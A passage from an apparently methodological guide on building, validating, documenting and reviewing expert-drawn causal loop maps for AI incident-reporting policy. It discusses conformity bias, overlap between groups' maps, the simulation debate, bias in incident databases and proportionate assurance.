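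Participants may also conform. Rouwette and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that dominant individuals, compliance and a leader who steers the discussion can bias a group session. An expert who depends on a regulator for funding may accept an arrow the regulator draws even if they don't believe it. The silent listing and written objections in the half-day agenda are meant to reduce this pressure. Separate workshops, as in the ditch study, reduce it further because people in one group can't defer to someone in another.

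Conformity makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a link is as likely to be real as not, and each expert judges such links correctly 70 per cent of the time. If three experts independently say the link is real, the probability that they are right is:

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370, or about 93 per cent

If the second and third experts followed the first, the probability is still 70 per cent. The finished map looks the same whether the experts agreed independently or followed the first. Experts who have all read the same influential report fall somewhere between these two cases, even if none of them feels pressure to agree.

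A sincere, well-informed consensus can still be wrong. The magazine case was difficult because the policy that would have helped was counterintuitive, so a group could easily agree on a worse one. It was therefore useful to simulate the decisions as well as ask the students how they felt about them.

Spekkink and colleagues reply that their map is a tool for learning, not a definitive representation of the system. On that view, a wrong arrow can still help if it starts a useful argument. This defence is fair while a group is choosing questions, but not once an official cites the map as a reason for a law. Whether the arrows are correct needs to be tested separately from whether the group agrees on them.

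### What this means for AI policy groups

None of these studies tested the four gains in a group working on AI policy. The research security workshops were on a related subject, but the evidence from them is participants' praise. *Exploring how features of epistemic trust influence system thinking* examines how trust in a source of information might affect what people learn from group modelling and from AI tools. It presents a preliminary causal loop diagram based on earlier literature, which provides hypotheses but no measurements of groups.

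Groups may gain less from mapping AI questions. One project that Rouwette and colleagues reviewed brought no insight, common language, consensus or commitment. Its issue was politically sensitive and too broad to focus on, as many AI questions are. Commitment also depends on who attends. The Dutch map reached the organisations writing the regional plan, but a panel of outside AI experts can't commit a ministry to anything.

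An organiser could measure some of the gains with little extra work. Before the workshop, each participant would privately write down whether five important links are positive or negative, define two variables, and predict how a colleague from another profession would answer. They would repeat this after the workshop and again a month later. The answers about links would measure agreement, the definitions would measure shared vocabulary, and the predictions would measure mutual understanding.

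For example, suppose eight experts split five to three on whether legal exposure reduces reporting. Of the 28 possible pairs of experts, 13 agree, or 46 per cent. If the split after the workshop is seven to one, 21 pairs agree, or 75 per cent. If the split returns to five to three a month later, the two who changed their answers had probably gone along with the group. To measure commitment, the organiser can count how many of the tasks assigned at the end of the workshop were completed within six months.

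## Testing whether a map is right

A group of experts can agree on every arrow in a map and still be wrong. Validation means testing whether a map describes the system well enough for its stated purpose. A team can check a numerical forecast by comparing it with what happened, but a qualitative map has no number to compare, so the team has to decide what "right" means before it can choose a test.

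### What "right" can mean

A map might be right in the sense that its links are true. For the incident reporting map, this would mean that legal exposure makes companies report less. Causal Map (2026), a maker of mapping software, distinguishes such facts from claims that a particular person made. A cognitive map records the claims. A team can use its notes to check whether someone made a claim, but it needs evidence from outside the workshop to check whether the claim is true.

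A map with only true links can still mislead if its boundary leaves out something important. Even if all 12 links on the incident reporting map are true, a ministry that relied on it would overlook the possibility of deterrence, which Kesari's study of data breach laws raised.

A map can also be right in the sense that it serves its purpose. George Richardson, who co-wrote the workshop scripts described earlier, ties a model's validity to its purpose. He argues in *Problems for the Future of System Dynamics* that a model built for court testimony should meet different standards from one that helps a small board of directors think about strategy. Likewise, a map meant to generate research questions can include doubtful links if the team marks them. But people can find a false map useful, so every map should be tested, and its purpose should determine how strict the tests are.

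The times in this table are rough estimates for a map with 12 links.

| Test | Effort | Faults it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Read each link aloud as a claim | 15 minutes | Vague variables, reversed arrows, missing steps |
| Ask what would show each link to be false | One or two hours | Links that nobody could ever check |
| Compare the links with studies and data | Several days | Links that the evidence contradicts |
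| Ask experts who were not in the room | One or two weeks, mostly waiting | Missing causes and shared blind spots |
| Have a second group map the same question | Another workshop | Links that depend on who attended |
| Simulate the map | Weeks or months | Loops that can't produce the behaviour they are meant to explain |

### Reading and challenging each link

Burns, in *Validation of Causal Loop Diagrams*, treats every link as a separate hypothesis and adapts eight tests from the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt. On the incident reporting map, they could raise these questions:

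| Test | Question for the group |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Do reports alarm the public directly, or is "news stories about AI incidents" missing in between? |
| Existence of the variable | What are the units of "lessons shared"? Warnings issued per year? |
| Existence of the link | Do legislators really respond to public concern about AI? |
| Sufficient cause | Can shared lessons reduce incidents if companies have no staff to act on them? |
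| Additional causes | Could reports rise just because companies sell more AI products? |
| Reversal | Do companies report more because they value reporting, or value it because they already do it? |
| Predicted effects | If slow replies discourage reporting, do the companies that wait longest cut their reports most? |
| Tautology | If someone adds "unread reports", is that just another name for the backlog? |

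An arrow can fail in more than one way. Burns gives the example of an arrow from revenues to sales. If both words refer to the same money, the arrow is a tautology. If it means that revenue pays for more salespeople, who then sell more, the map is missing "salespeople" between the two.

The wording matters when someone reads a link aloud. Richardson (1986), in *Problems with causal‐loop diagrams*, identified a fault in the usual "same direction" and "opposite direction" definitions. *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, also by Richardson, illustrates it with an epidemic. When infections slow down, the number of people who can still catch the disease keeps shrinking, although the minus sign on the arrow might suggest that it should rise. The bank balance that kept growing while the interest fell shows the same problem.

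A critic who sees the regulator's backlog grow while companies file fewer reports might likewise wrongly conclude that the plus sign between the two is a mistake. Richardson advises testing each sign by imagining an increase in the cause. A careful modeller would also say that the effect ends up higher or lower "than it would have been". Richardson thinks this wording hides the real issue, which is that the backlog accumulates, and prefers to draw a box around any variable that accumulates. In a complete model, every loop contains at least one such variable.

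Burns argues that nobody can verify a link unless both variables are measurable, and gives "observation leads to intuition" as an example of an untestable link. Burns adds that this becomes a problem only when somebody challenges the link. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn are less strict and accept variables that nobody has measured, such as public trust. A reasonable compromise is to keep an unmeasured variable if the group can write down an observation that would count against the link. For example, the group could agree to doubt the link from legal exposure to reports if legislators protect reports from use in court and companies don't file more of them over the next two years. That result wouldn't disprove the link, since something else could have lowered reporting in the same period.

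If time is short, the team should start by checking the arrows that run straight into the outcome. *Exploring and Mapping Expert Views on the Mechanisms Contributing to Patients’ Demand* reports that, in sessions on why patients ask for low-value medical care, direct links mostly reflected the experts' first thoughts. Indirect routes often emerged after deliberation, and the researchers considered them more detailed and gave them priority. A half-day workshop has less time for this deliberation, so more first thoughts may remain on the map.

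### Comparing the map with evidence

*Understanding the impact of exposure to adverse socioeconomic conditions on chronic stress* describes a map that the research team drew as a group and then checked by searching the literature for evidence that confirmed or contested it. The team also used the search to decide which parts of the system they needed and to refine the variables. Looking for evidence against a link matters most, because people who have just drawn an arrow tend to notice studies that support it. One safeguard is to have someone else search for the opposite claim, such as "legal exposure increases reporting".

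Some researchers count how many participants mention a link. *Farming system dynamics and sustainability pathways in three districts of Jimma zone*, a 2026 study in Ethiopia, keeps a link only if at least three participants reported it and it came up in at least two separate interviews or group discussions. Requiring two occasions stops one persuasive person from getting a link onto the map by convincing everyone else in the room. But the rule would also exclude any link that came from a single workshop, however many participants supported it.

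Such a rule favours common beliefs, as the workshop vote on variables does, and could remove a true link that only the nurse knows about. The Ethiopian researchers kept a record of the links they dropped, so a later team could still investigate them.

A team can also check a map against the interviews used to build it. *How can health be further integrated in urban development policymaking* describes a test in which researchers attached supporting interview quotations to the map's structure. This can catch arrows that a modeller invented, but not an interviewee's mistakes, because the quotation will still match the arrow.

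### Asking experts who weren't in the room

Burns recommends giving the map to an outside "scrutinizer" before anyone uses it, partly because modellers become attached to their own diagrams. Published studies use "validation" for reviews that vary widely in independence. In the urban development study, the map was reviewed by two of the paper's own authors, who had expertise in public administration and government decision-making. *Utilizing Causal Loop Diagramming to Explore a Research and Evaluation Capacity Building* describes a two-hour validation workshop with five earlier interviewees and three of the partnership's managers. The participants could judge whether the map reflected their experience, but those who had supplied its content were less likely to notice what they had all overlooked.

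Nine specialists in maternal and newborn health reviewed the maps in *Advancing the application of systems thinking in health*, a study of newborn deaths in Uganda. Most worked in Uganda, but others were based in Peru and Norway or worked for the World Health Organization. The researchers asked them whether each variable and link existed, whether any arrow pointed the wrong way and which important causes were missing. Reviewers can criticise a map more easily when asked these questions than when asked for general comments.

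Reviewers may still skim a map and approve it. To find out how closely they read, the team could reverse five arrows and tell them that the draft contains some deliberate errors. If the reviewers catch only two, their lack of objection to the other arrows is weak evidence that those arrows are right. The team must correct all five before anyone else sees the map.

### Whether a second group would draw the same map

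A second group can test how much the map depends on who happened to attend. Suppose one group draws 40 links, another draws 50, and 18 links appear on both maps. Adding 40 and 50 counts the shared links twice, so the number of distinct links is:

40 + 50 − 18 = 72

The overlap is 18 / 72, or 25 per cent.

This figure is easier to interpret alongside the overlap expected by chance. If both groups work with the same 20 variables, there are 380 possible links. Two groups that picked 40 and 50 of them at random would share about five (40 × 50 / 380), an overlap of about 6 per cent. The groups in the example share far more, so they have some knowledge or assumptions in common. The highest possible overlap is 80 per cent, because the smaller map has only 40 links to match the larger map's 50.

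The overlap can also give a rough idea of how many links both groups missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Applied to the two maps, their formula gives:

40 × 50 / 18 = about 111 links

Together the groups drew 72 different links, so about 39 would be missing from both maps. The formula assumes that every link was real and equally easy to think of, and that the two groups worked independently. If both groups were made up of machine-learning researchers, they would share blind spots, and the true number of missing links would be higher. If many of the links were mistakes that only one group made, the number would be lower.

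Before counting links, someone has to decide which factors match. *Policy options for surgical mentoring*, a study in Zambia, compared maps from four workshops. Two reviewers independently matched factors with the same meaning, and a third helped when they disagreed. The researchers then counted how many times each link appeared across the maps. They also put factors into the same cluster if a chain of matches connected them, so a cluster can contain factors with different meanings. For example, "incidents reported" might match "incidents known to the regulator", which might match "incidents investigated", although a regulator investigates only some of the incidents it knows about.

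These choices can change the result a lot. If a more generous reviewer found six more shared links, the overlap would be 24 / 66, or 36 per cent. Differences in detail can also hide agreement. One group may draw two arrows, from reports to backlog and from backlog to speed of feedback, while the other draws a single arrow from reports to speed of feedback. The groups are making the same claim but share no links here. The team should therefore compare loops and routes as well as single links. It should also list shared links with opposite signs separately.

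People who start from the same sentence predict different consequences. Browne and Nabavi's *If this, then that, then what?* describes a 2023 experiment with 30 postgraduate students who were new to modelling. The students first wrote what would happen if a workplace introduced AI. They then wrote three possible results of that first effect, one that made things better, one that left them about the same and one that made them worse. The session took about 45 minutes and produced 131 causal hypotheses. Browne and Nabavi sorted these into 34 groups, each pairing one type of first effect with one type of later effect, such as automation leading to changes in employment.

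The total of 131 exaggerates the students' disagreement because they were each asked for three different outcomes. The first step is a fairer measure because they weren't asked for variety there. The 39 answers fell into five categories: employment (13), automation (11), efficiency (10), productivity (3) and quality (2). Two answers picked at random would have about a 25 per cent chance of being in the same category.

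Different answers can both be true, since AI can automate tasks and also put people out of work. The experiment shows how much people vary in what they think of first, which matters in a workshop where the first few suggestions shape the map. Browne and Nabavi suggest using the answers to build many small models instead of one. They also warn that following up only the most common links may reinforce groupthink. The students were not experts on AI and work, so specialists' answers might vary less.

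### The dispute over maps without simulation

Simulation is the only one of these tests that checks whether the loops, acting together, can produce the behaviour the group wants to explain, but it also takes the most work. Since the 1980s, practitioners have argued about whether a map that nobody has simulated can support conclusions about policy.

In *Problems for the Future of System Dynamics*, Richardson argues that people can infer a system's behaviour from a map only when the map is extremely simple or when they recognise a structure that someone has already tested by simulation. The backlog loop might be simple enough by itself, but the whole incident reporting map isn't, because four loops pass through the same variable and some of them work against each other.

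Coyle defended unsimulated maps in a 1999 keynote address, *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics*, and returned to the question in a journal paper in 2000. After more than 30 years of building simulations, Coyle did not claim that anyone could reliably read a system's behaviour from a complex diagram, but argued that a diagram can still be useful and that adding numbers may then provide little except false confidence. A diagram can put a complicated problem on one page, show people with different interests that they are part of the same system, and serve as an agenda for their meetings.

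Coyle worried most about "soft" variables, such as satisfaction or morale, that have no natural unit. Modellers often represent their effects as multipliers. Suppose a company would report 80 incidents a year under ideal conditions, and fear of lawsuits, slow replies and poor training would each halve that number. If the effects multiply, the company reports 80 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 incidents. If only the worst obstacle matters, it reports 40. The map's arrows are the same in both cases. Coyle had seen models with as many as ten multipliers, where choosing between multiplying the effects and counting only the worst could change the result about 500-fold.

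Coyle's longest example is a 1977 simulation of the collapse of the Maya civilisation. According to the theory, the ruling elite responded to threats to its prestige by building more monuments. This took workers away from farming, so food ran short and deaths rose, and the elite built still more monuments. Coyle thought the diagram showed how such a collapse could happen, but the simulation needed numbers that nobody had, such as a 75-year period over which the elite averaged its monument building. In the simulation, about three million people died within a decade of the year 800, and almost nobody was left by about 820. In reality, the Maya put up their last dated monuments around 889, and millions of their descendants live in Guatemala today.

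Coyle concluded that the modellers should have stopped at the diagram, but the example also supports running a simulation. The diagram seemed to explain the collapse. Only the simulation showed that this version of the theory, with these numbers, led to something that never happened, though the theory might have survived with better numbers.

Testability is central to Homer and Oliva's (2001) reply, *Maps and models in system dynamics*. They argue that simulation nearly always adds value, even when data are poor and some variables are soft, because it can be formally tested. Even if the uncertainty is too great for a firm conclusion, a simulation can show what information would make one possible. Similarly, the arithmetic on the incident reporting map couldn't settle whether a stronger duty would bring in more reports, but it showed that the answer depends on whether one unit of legal exposure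 lowers reports by more or less than 1.2 units. Homer and Oliva recommend simulation for analysing how a system changes over time whenever the stakes are significant and there is enough time and money.

In *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, Coyle (2001) agreed with much of this but doubted that simulation is always worthwhile. Coyle thought that when a model contains many poorly understood soft relationships, the risk of misleading people could outweigh any benefit. Coyle also pointed out that both sides were relying largely on personal experience and anecdotes, and called for research to test their positions.

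About 20 years later, Jack Homer proposed a compromise on a blog. The System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence* borrows from biomedical research the idea of grading evidence. An "A" requires strong evidence for the causal structure, a good match between the model's output and historical records, and a model that people can reliably test. A qualitative map can earn a "B" at best, so it can never be decisive. But Homer also asks simulation modellers to accept that a model without enough evidence may be no more reliable than a well-developed map. Homer is a party to the dispute, and his scale is based on the view that only a simulation can justify a confident decision.

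Clancy and Zaini, in *Bridging the Divide*, say that causal loop diagrams share four of the five defining characteristics of simulation models, including feedback and delays. The only difference is that with a diagram, people work through the relationships in their heads instead of writing equations. This may help the two camps work together, but it doesn't resolve the dispute, because Richardson doubts that people can reliably work through a complex map in their heads.

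Both sides accept that a complex diagram doesn't reveal how a system will behave. They disagree mainly about whether a simulation full of guesses is worth building. A ministry could follow Homer and Oliva's condition and decide based on the stakes. It may not need a simulation to choose its next research question, but it should want one before passing a law that depends on one loop being stronger than another.

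### AI incident records as evidence for links

Mapmakers looking for data on AI harms will probably turn to public incident databases, which are growing fast. The AI Incident Database contained 721 incidents on 1 August 2024 (Ledford, 2025, *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*) and 962 on 10 March 2025 (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). By October 2025 it contained more than 1,200, including 279 added since the start of that year (Hoffmann, 2025, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*).

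Hoffmann treats the increase as a sign that attempts to prevent harm may be falling short. That may be true, but the count would also rise if journalists wrote more about AI or volunteers submitted more articles. Some entries also concern old events, such as number 1,057, which is about a 2017 hate campaign that manipulated Google's image results. One entry can cover several harmful events, and the database includes near misses, so the count differs from the number of separate harms.

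The bigger problem is that the entries come mainly from news reports. Hoffmann warns that the database overrepresents incidents that attract attention or fit current debates. Suppose there are 100 deepfake scams and 400 cases in which scheduling software harms workers. If journalists cover 40 per cent of the scams and 5 per cent of the scheduling cases, the database will contain 40 scams and 20 scheduling cases. Someone who used those counts to decide which link to put on the map would choose the rarer harm.

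Ledford looked at how well two incident trackers represent harm to workers. The AI Incident Database had no filter for such cases, so Ledford searched its news reports for terms such as "hiring", "workplace" and "worker death" and read the results. Ledford found 57 labour-related incidents, about 8 per cent of the database. No single search term worked well. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but the term missed the other 51. "Compensation" matched 33 incidents, of which only 11 were relevant. The search would have missed any incident whose reports contained none of Ledford's terms, so 57 may be too low.

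The other tracker, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), had one relevant label, "workers", which it applied both to people whose jobs AI had changed and to people who build AI systems. Ledford found 600 US incidents with the label between January 2023 and August 2024, but the tracker classed 35 per cent of them as future threats. The figure was 70 per cent in the arts, entertainment and recreation. Strikes in Hollywood had received heavy coverage, which is weak evidence of how much AI harms workers in other industries.

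The study shows that the trackers make harm to workers hard to find and probably misrepresent which industries it affects. The study can't show how much harm to workers never reached the news, because Ledford could only search what the trackers contained.

Incident databases, like the reporting laws described earlier, miss harm that builds up gradually. Hoffmann's examples are AI's energy use, students' overreliance on AI and the effects of AI companions on human relationships. Other harms become visible only when someone compares many cases. After Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, a system that detects the sound of gunfire, officers answered about 70 of its alerts a day. A 2024 evaluation found that they became slower to respond to emergency calls and less likely to make an arrest. A group mapping police technology would want to include this link, which no single late arrival would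 have revealed.

News reports also rarely explain why an incident happened. Richards and colleagues, who examined 962 incidents with 4,743 related reports, note earlier criticism that media reports lack the technical detail developers need. The database's editors have tried to fill this gap by recording public responses from the organisations responsible, but since they started, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have had one. In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to failures of the AI system. For 48 others, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had designed the system to cause harm or had misused an ordinary one, which would be different links on a map, with different remedies.

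Official investigations provide much better evidence. Richards and colleagues cite Macrae's 2022 analysis of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Because regulators had published their investigations, Macrae could identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones.

Combining databases adds cases but doesn't remove these biases. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,705 articles from three collections to study how people respond to AI failures. All three collections rely on news media, and they define harm and incidents differently.

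One well-documented incident can still show that a link is possible. If a hospital's AI tool missed a tumour and the doctor trusted it, the group has a reason to draw an arrow from reliance on AI tools to missed diagnoses. Incident databases can't show how strong that link is, because they don't record how many patients the tool assessed or how often doctors miss tumours without it.

In the incident reporting map, public concern about AI gives journalists a reason to cover more incidents, so the number of database entries can rise while the number of incidents stays the same. A team that used the entries to test whether reports affect public concern could therefore mistake an effect of concern for its cause. Injury records and staff surveys would be a better test for harm to workers, because they don't depend on news coverage.

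## Documentation, peer review and use as evidence for AI policy

An official who uses a map usually wasn't at the workshop, so they need a record of how the group made the map before they can judge it. They can't tell from the diagram alone whether an arrow came from a published study or from a remark that nobody had time to question.

### What the record should contain

A one-page account of the workshop and a table of links are enough for most rapid exercises. The account should cover:

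- the focal question, the agenda and how long the group spent drawing links
- each participant's role and type of employer, who chose the participants and why, and who declined
- everyone's declared interests, including those of the organiser and whoever paid
- any draft the group saw, whether a person or a language model made it
- who redrew or merged the maps, and whether participants checked the result

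On most of these points, de Troya and colleagues set a good example in their study of the Dutch welfare tool. They give a reason for inviting each group and explain that they left out the tool's developers because the study was mainly about the city's register. Readers can dispute that reason, which they could not do if the study had only listed its participants. However, the researchers gave the city a made-up name, which makes it harder for readers to look up the register entry.

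Participants' interests need to be disclosed with particular care in AI because companies know the most about their own systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute warns in *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* that AI risk management is on course to suit the workflows and expertise of large technology companies without reducing harm enough. Readers can take these interests into account if they can see, for example, that four of eight participants worked for AI developers.

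Each arrow has its own row in the link table. This is the row for the disputed link on the incident reporting map, with the columns listed downwards to fit the page. The participants and their answers are fictional, but the survey is real.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Link and sign | Legal exposure → reports filed, minus |
| Reason | Companies read the rules narrowly or keep quiet |
| Proposed by | Lawyer at an AI company |
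| Declared interest | The employer would benefit if courts couldn't use the reports |
| Private answers before discussion | 5 minus, 3 plus |
| Private answers after discussion | 7 minus, 1 plus |
| Remaining objection | A company that fears fines may report more, to avoid a penalty for silence |
| Outside evidence | 72 per cent of physicians in a survey cited by Wei and Heim said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't use the reports |
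| Limits of the evidence | Stated intentions, from individuals, in healthcare |
| Status | Disputed; send to research |

A diagram would show all this as one arrow with a minus sign. The row records that two people changed their answers during the discussion, and that the lawyer who proposed the link had something to gain from it. The physicians also stood to gain from legal protection, so the outside evidence is less independent of that interest than it first appears.

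If each link has its own row and a row takes five minutes to fill in, a map with 12 links takes an hour to document and one with 60 links takes five hours. If time is short, the team can fill in every column for the links that support a recommendation and give only the sign, reason and source for the rest.

The documentation should include a shorter list of rejected links, with the reason for each. For example, the incident reporting map has no arrow from legal exposure to incidents, although fear of lawsuits might make companies more careful. If the list shows that the group discussed this arrow and rejected it for lack of evidence from AI companies, a reader can argue with the decision.

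The person who merges maps should also keep a log of which labels they combined and why. If they treat "response time" and "quality of reply" as the same variable, they may remove a real disagreement about what companies want from the regulator.

### How well researchers document published maps

Most published maps do not meet this standard. In *Strengthening a weak link*, Jalali and Beaulieu (2023) reviewed 72 articles from 2018 to 2021 that contained causal loop diagrams. Half came from *System Dynamics Review*, the field's leading journal, and half were highly cited articles from other journals.

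| Question | Fully | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the article say in plain language how the authors made the diagram? | 44% | – | 56% |
| Can a reader work out the method from the whole article? | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Can a reader find the source of each link? | 25% | 54% | 13% |

The last row leaves out six articles (8 per cent) whose diagrams had links based on people's own input. Jalali and Beaulieu didn't score these because they thought that citing a source for each link didn't apply in the same way, though they note that a team can still attribute links to individuals. The review therefore provides the least information about diagrams made by groups of experts.

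Sixteen of the leading journal's 36 articles identified the source of every link, compared with two of the 36 from other journals. Articles in the two groups were about equally likely to state their method.

The criteria were basic, and the reviewers didn't check whether the signs were right or the variables were clear. They may also have been too harsh on some articles, since an earlier paper in the same series could have explained the sources.

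Jalali and Beaulieu make recommendations for each way of building a diagram. Readers should always be able to find the source of every link and identify the authors' own assumptions, for instance by a different line style. Teams that build a map in a group should describe the participants and facilitators, the workshop set-up, the scripts and how they combined contributions. Authors who build a diagram from their own understanding should state their assumptions and preferably add another source. If a journal's word limit leaves no room for these details, they can go in an online appendix.

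Some of the examples they praise would be easy to copy. A 2016 diagram of depression has a citation number on each arrow, and a 2011 map uses wider arrows for links with stronger evidence. A rapid map could use solid lines for links with outside evidence and dotted lines for links that rest only on the group's judgement.

### What peer review can and can't check

Journals normally send articles to reviewers before accepting them, so the gaps that Jalali and Beaulieu found show that review doesn't guarantee good documentation.

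A reviewer with the diagram and the link table can check whether each loop is correctly labelled as reinforcing or balancing, whether the cited studies support the sign on each link, and whether the recommendations go further than the evidence. A specialist may also spot a missing cause. But a reviewer can't tell from a manuscript whether a participant kept quiet because they agreed or because they had given up, or whether a second group would have drawn the same map. Reviewers also have too little time to read the studies behind every link, since four hours on a map with 60 links leaves four minutes for each.

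Journal review is the most independent of the usual forms of review because an editor chooses outside reviewers and can reject the paper. It can also be very slow. Jalali and Beaulieu submitted their article in May 2022, and the journal accepted it 17 months later after several revisions.

A research institute can review its own work faster. RAND, a non-profit institute that advises governments, states that all its research reports undergo rigorous peer review. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) come with guidance for reviewing projects at the start, while they are in progress, and when they are finished. Early review is especially useful for a workshop, because a reviewer who sees that the invitation list lacks, for example, a nurse can say so while there is still time to invite one.

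The weakness is that the institute chooses the reviewers and has its own reputation and clients to consider. RAND's *Research Integrity* page promises to avoid real and apparent financial conflicts of interest, but this is RAND's own account, and readers don't normally see the reviews.

A ministry that relies on an institute's internal review can ask the institute how that review works. On Think Tanks, a website about policy research organisations, describes a model process in which review is mandatory and written. The institute specifies which products are reviewed, who picks the reviewers and what criteria they use. One common criterion is whether the work meets the terms of the contract, which matters more to the client than to other readers. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to address reviewers' conflicts of interest, including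 ties to businesses the agency regulates. For an AI map, this would mean asking whether a reviewer has worked for or been funded by a company that the proposed rule would affect.

Forum comments are the fastest and least reliable form of review. Anyone can respond within hours, including experts no editor would have thought to ask, and everyone can read the criticism. But commenters don't have to read the whole map, and they respond to whatever interests them. On a map with 60 arrows, ten comments might all be about one controversial arrow, leaving the other 59 unchecked.

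The main AI governance maps have gone through different amounts of review. Cremer and Whittlestone published their map of warning signs in a journal in 2021. Losi's 2023 map of regulation appears in Koessler and Schuett's review of risk assessment techniques, which is a preprint, a paper made public without waiting for a journal. The Dutch map is in a preprint from August 2026. WillPetillo and colleagues posted the AI Safety Camp simulation on a forum in June 2026, inviting critiques and linking to full documentation.

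The type of publication is a poor guide to how much evidence a map contains. Two people drew the arrows in the journal's map, while the Dutch study involved eight people from outside the research team. The Dutch map also shows what each group contributed. An ethics council reviewed the Dutch study, but such councils mainly protect participants and don't check a map's arrows.

### Publishing early or waiting for review

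Government deadlines rarely leave time for journal publication. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* came out as a preprint in December 2024, while officials were still working on the guidance the EU AI Act requires for companies that provide general-purpose AI. The EU published the resulting code of practice in July 2025. If the researchers had waited 17 months for a journal, their work would have appeared about ten months after the code.

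Delay also tends to favour whoever benefits from the current rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that in earlier debates, including those over tobacco and fossil fuels, calls for better evidence helped industries downplay a problem's urgency and delay regulation. It therefore recommends that governments start with rules that help people identify, study and debate AI risks, and lists 15 goals for such rules. This is a good argument for publishing a map early to show what nobody has studied yet. It is a much weaker argument for basing a penalty on that map, because a penalty may not produce any new evidence.

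People may trust an unreviewed diagram more than they should. Jalali and Beaulieu quote the system dynamics researcher John Sterman, who warned that a poorly tested diagram can do more harm than the mistaken beliefs it replaces, because it gives people false confidence and makes their mistakes harder to correct. Public Policy Design warns that a map may make sense only to its makers. Outsiders can't easily challenge such a map.

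The team should print the date, the number of participants and the words "unreviewed draft" inside the image, as well as stating the map's limits in the text, because people copy diagrams into slides without the text. People who cite a map can also leave out its limits, as happened with Cremer and Whittlestone's map.

Formal review can also follow early publication. Wei and Heim released their study of incident reporting in 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of a major AI conference in 2026. A ministry could publish a map with its consultation, let respondents correct it, and commission a review only if it wants to use the map for something more consequential. Publishing early makes most sense for consultation questions, because the people who answer them can also point out errors in the map.

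### Proportionate checks in the UK government

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) sets out how British officials should decide how much checking a piece of analysis needs, and it covers every kind of government analysis. Its main principle is that checks should be proportionate to the complexity of the analysis and the harm an error could do. An analysis needs more checking if a decision depends heavily on it, if the method is new, or if the decision will significantly affect the public. A map used as one of five sources for a research plan therefore needs much less checking than the same map used as the only evidence for a law.

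The guidance lists systems thinking as one technique that can help officials and analysts define a problem at the start of a project. If the technique is complex or the project is critical to the department, an independent reviewer may need to check how the team ran that stage too.

Even for quick work, the person who does the analysis can't also be the assurer, who is formally responsible for checking it. The modeller therefore can't be the assurer for a rapid map, but a colleague who wasn't at the workshop could spend an afternoon comparing the map with the notes. The energy department trains its staff to check analysis by giving them a model with deliberate errors. The equivalent for a map would be to give reviewers one with reversed arrows.

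The Government Analysis Function also recommends a log of assumptions that records the reason for each one, when it was made, who approved it, how reliable it is and how large its effect is. The link table covers most of this, but a qualitative map can't show how large an effect is. The team should write "unknown" in the column for effect size, because an invented number would look like a finding.

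If there isn't time for every check, analysts should deal with the greatest risks first and tell the person who commissioned the work what remains. They can do this in an assurance statement, which lists the checks and the known limits. For the incident reporting map, it might read:

*Eight experts drew this map on 3 March 2027. An official who did not attend compared it with the notes and corrected two signs. Nobody has checked the two links through public concern against outside evidence. Use the map to choose research and consultation questions, but not to set reporting thresholds or penalties. Do not use it after 3 March 2028 without a new review.*

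The guidance calls the last sentence a sunset date, which is useful for AI maps because a new law or product can make an arrow wrong while the file stays unchanged. The guidance also allows for emergencies in which the need for an answer outweighs the risk of poor quality, but the official making the decision still has to know which checks the team skipped.

### A graded rule for incident and risk policy

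Under the proportionate approach to AI incidents and risks, the more a decision could hurt people if the map is wrong, the more evidence it needs besides the map.

| Use | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Research agenda, consultation questions, list of side effects to monitor | A rapid map, its link table, and a check by someone who wasn't at the workshop |
| Choice of indicators, or a voluntary trial of a reporting form | The same, plus comments from outside experts and a search for evidence against the main links |
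| Threshold for reporting or escalating an incident | Agreed definitions, data on how many cases fall on each side, and a trial on past incidents |
| Penalties | Evidence of how companies respond to penalties, plus legal advice and an estimate of costs |
| Risk estimates | Data or structured expert judgements on likelihood and severity, with reasons |

A rapid map is enough for the uses in the top row because mistakes there do little harm. A wrong arrow might lead to a wasted study or a consultation question that interests nobody. These uses also fit Paz's account of mapping in AI governance, which aims to find places to intervene and "does not seek exhaustive prediction". A wrong threshold or penalty, by contrast, affects companies and members of the public who had no part in the workshop.

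Much of the evidence for the stricter uses doesn't exist yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides organisations' management of risks from the most capable general-purpose AI into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and reduction. A map can help with planning, by setting the scope, and with identification, by showing how harm might arise. A map without numbers doesn't supply the estimates of likelihood and severity that analysis requires, or the decision about how much risk is acceptable that evaluation requires.

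Ziosi and colleagues find unresolved problems at all five stages, and note that most AI risk standards predate these general-purpose systems. They sort the problems by whether experts lack a scientific consensus, new practices conflict with established risk management, or organisations fail to apply methods that experts already accept. A ministry could sort the gaps on its map in the same way. More research would help if nobody knows how legal exposure affects reporting, but if companies are ignoring an accepted method, the ministry needs better enforcement. The researchers also warn that a topic with few listed problems may just be poorly understood, and so may a part of a map with few arrows.

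It is unsettled how to count incidents against a threshold. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Suppose a rule requires an urgent investigation after ten incidents in a month, and one AI tool recommends the same wrong dose for 12 patients. The regulator could count this as one incident, which would not trigger an investigation, or as 12, which would. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, so a regulator has little data on how many more reports a lower threshold would bring in.

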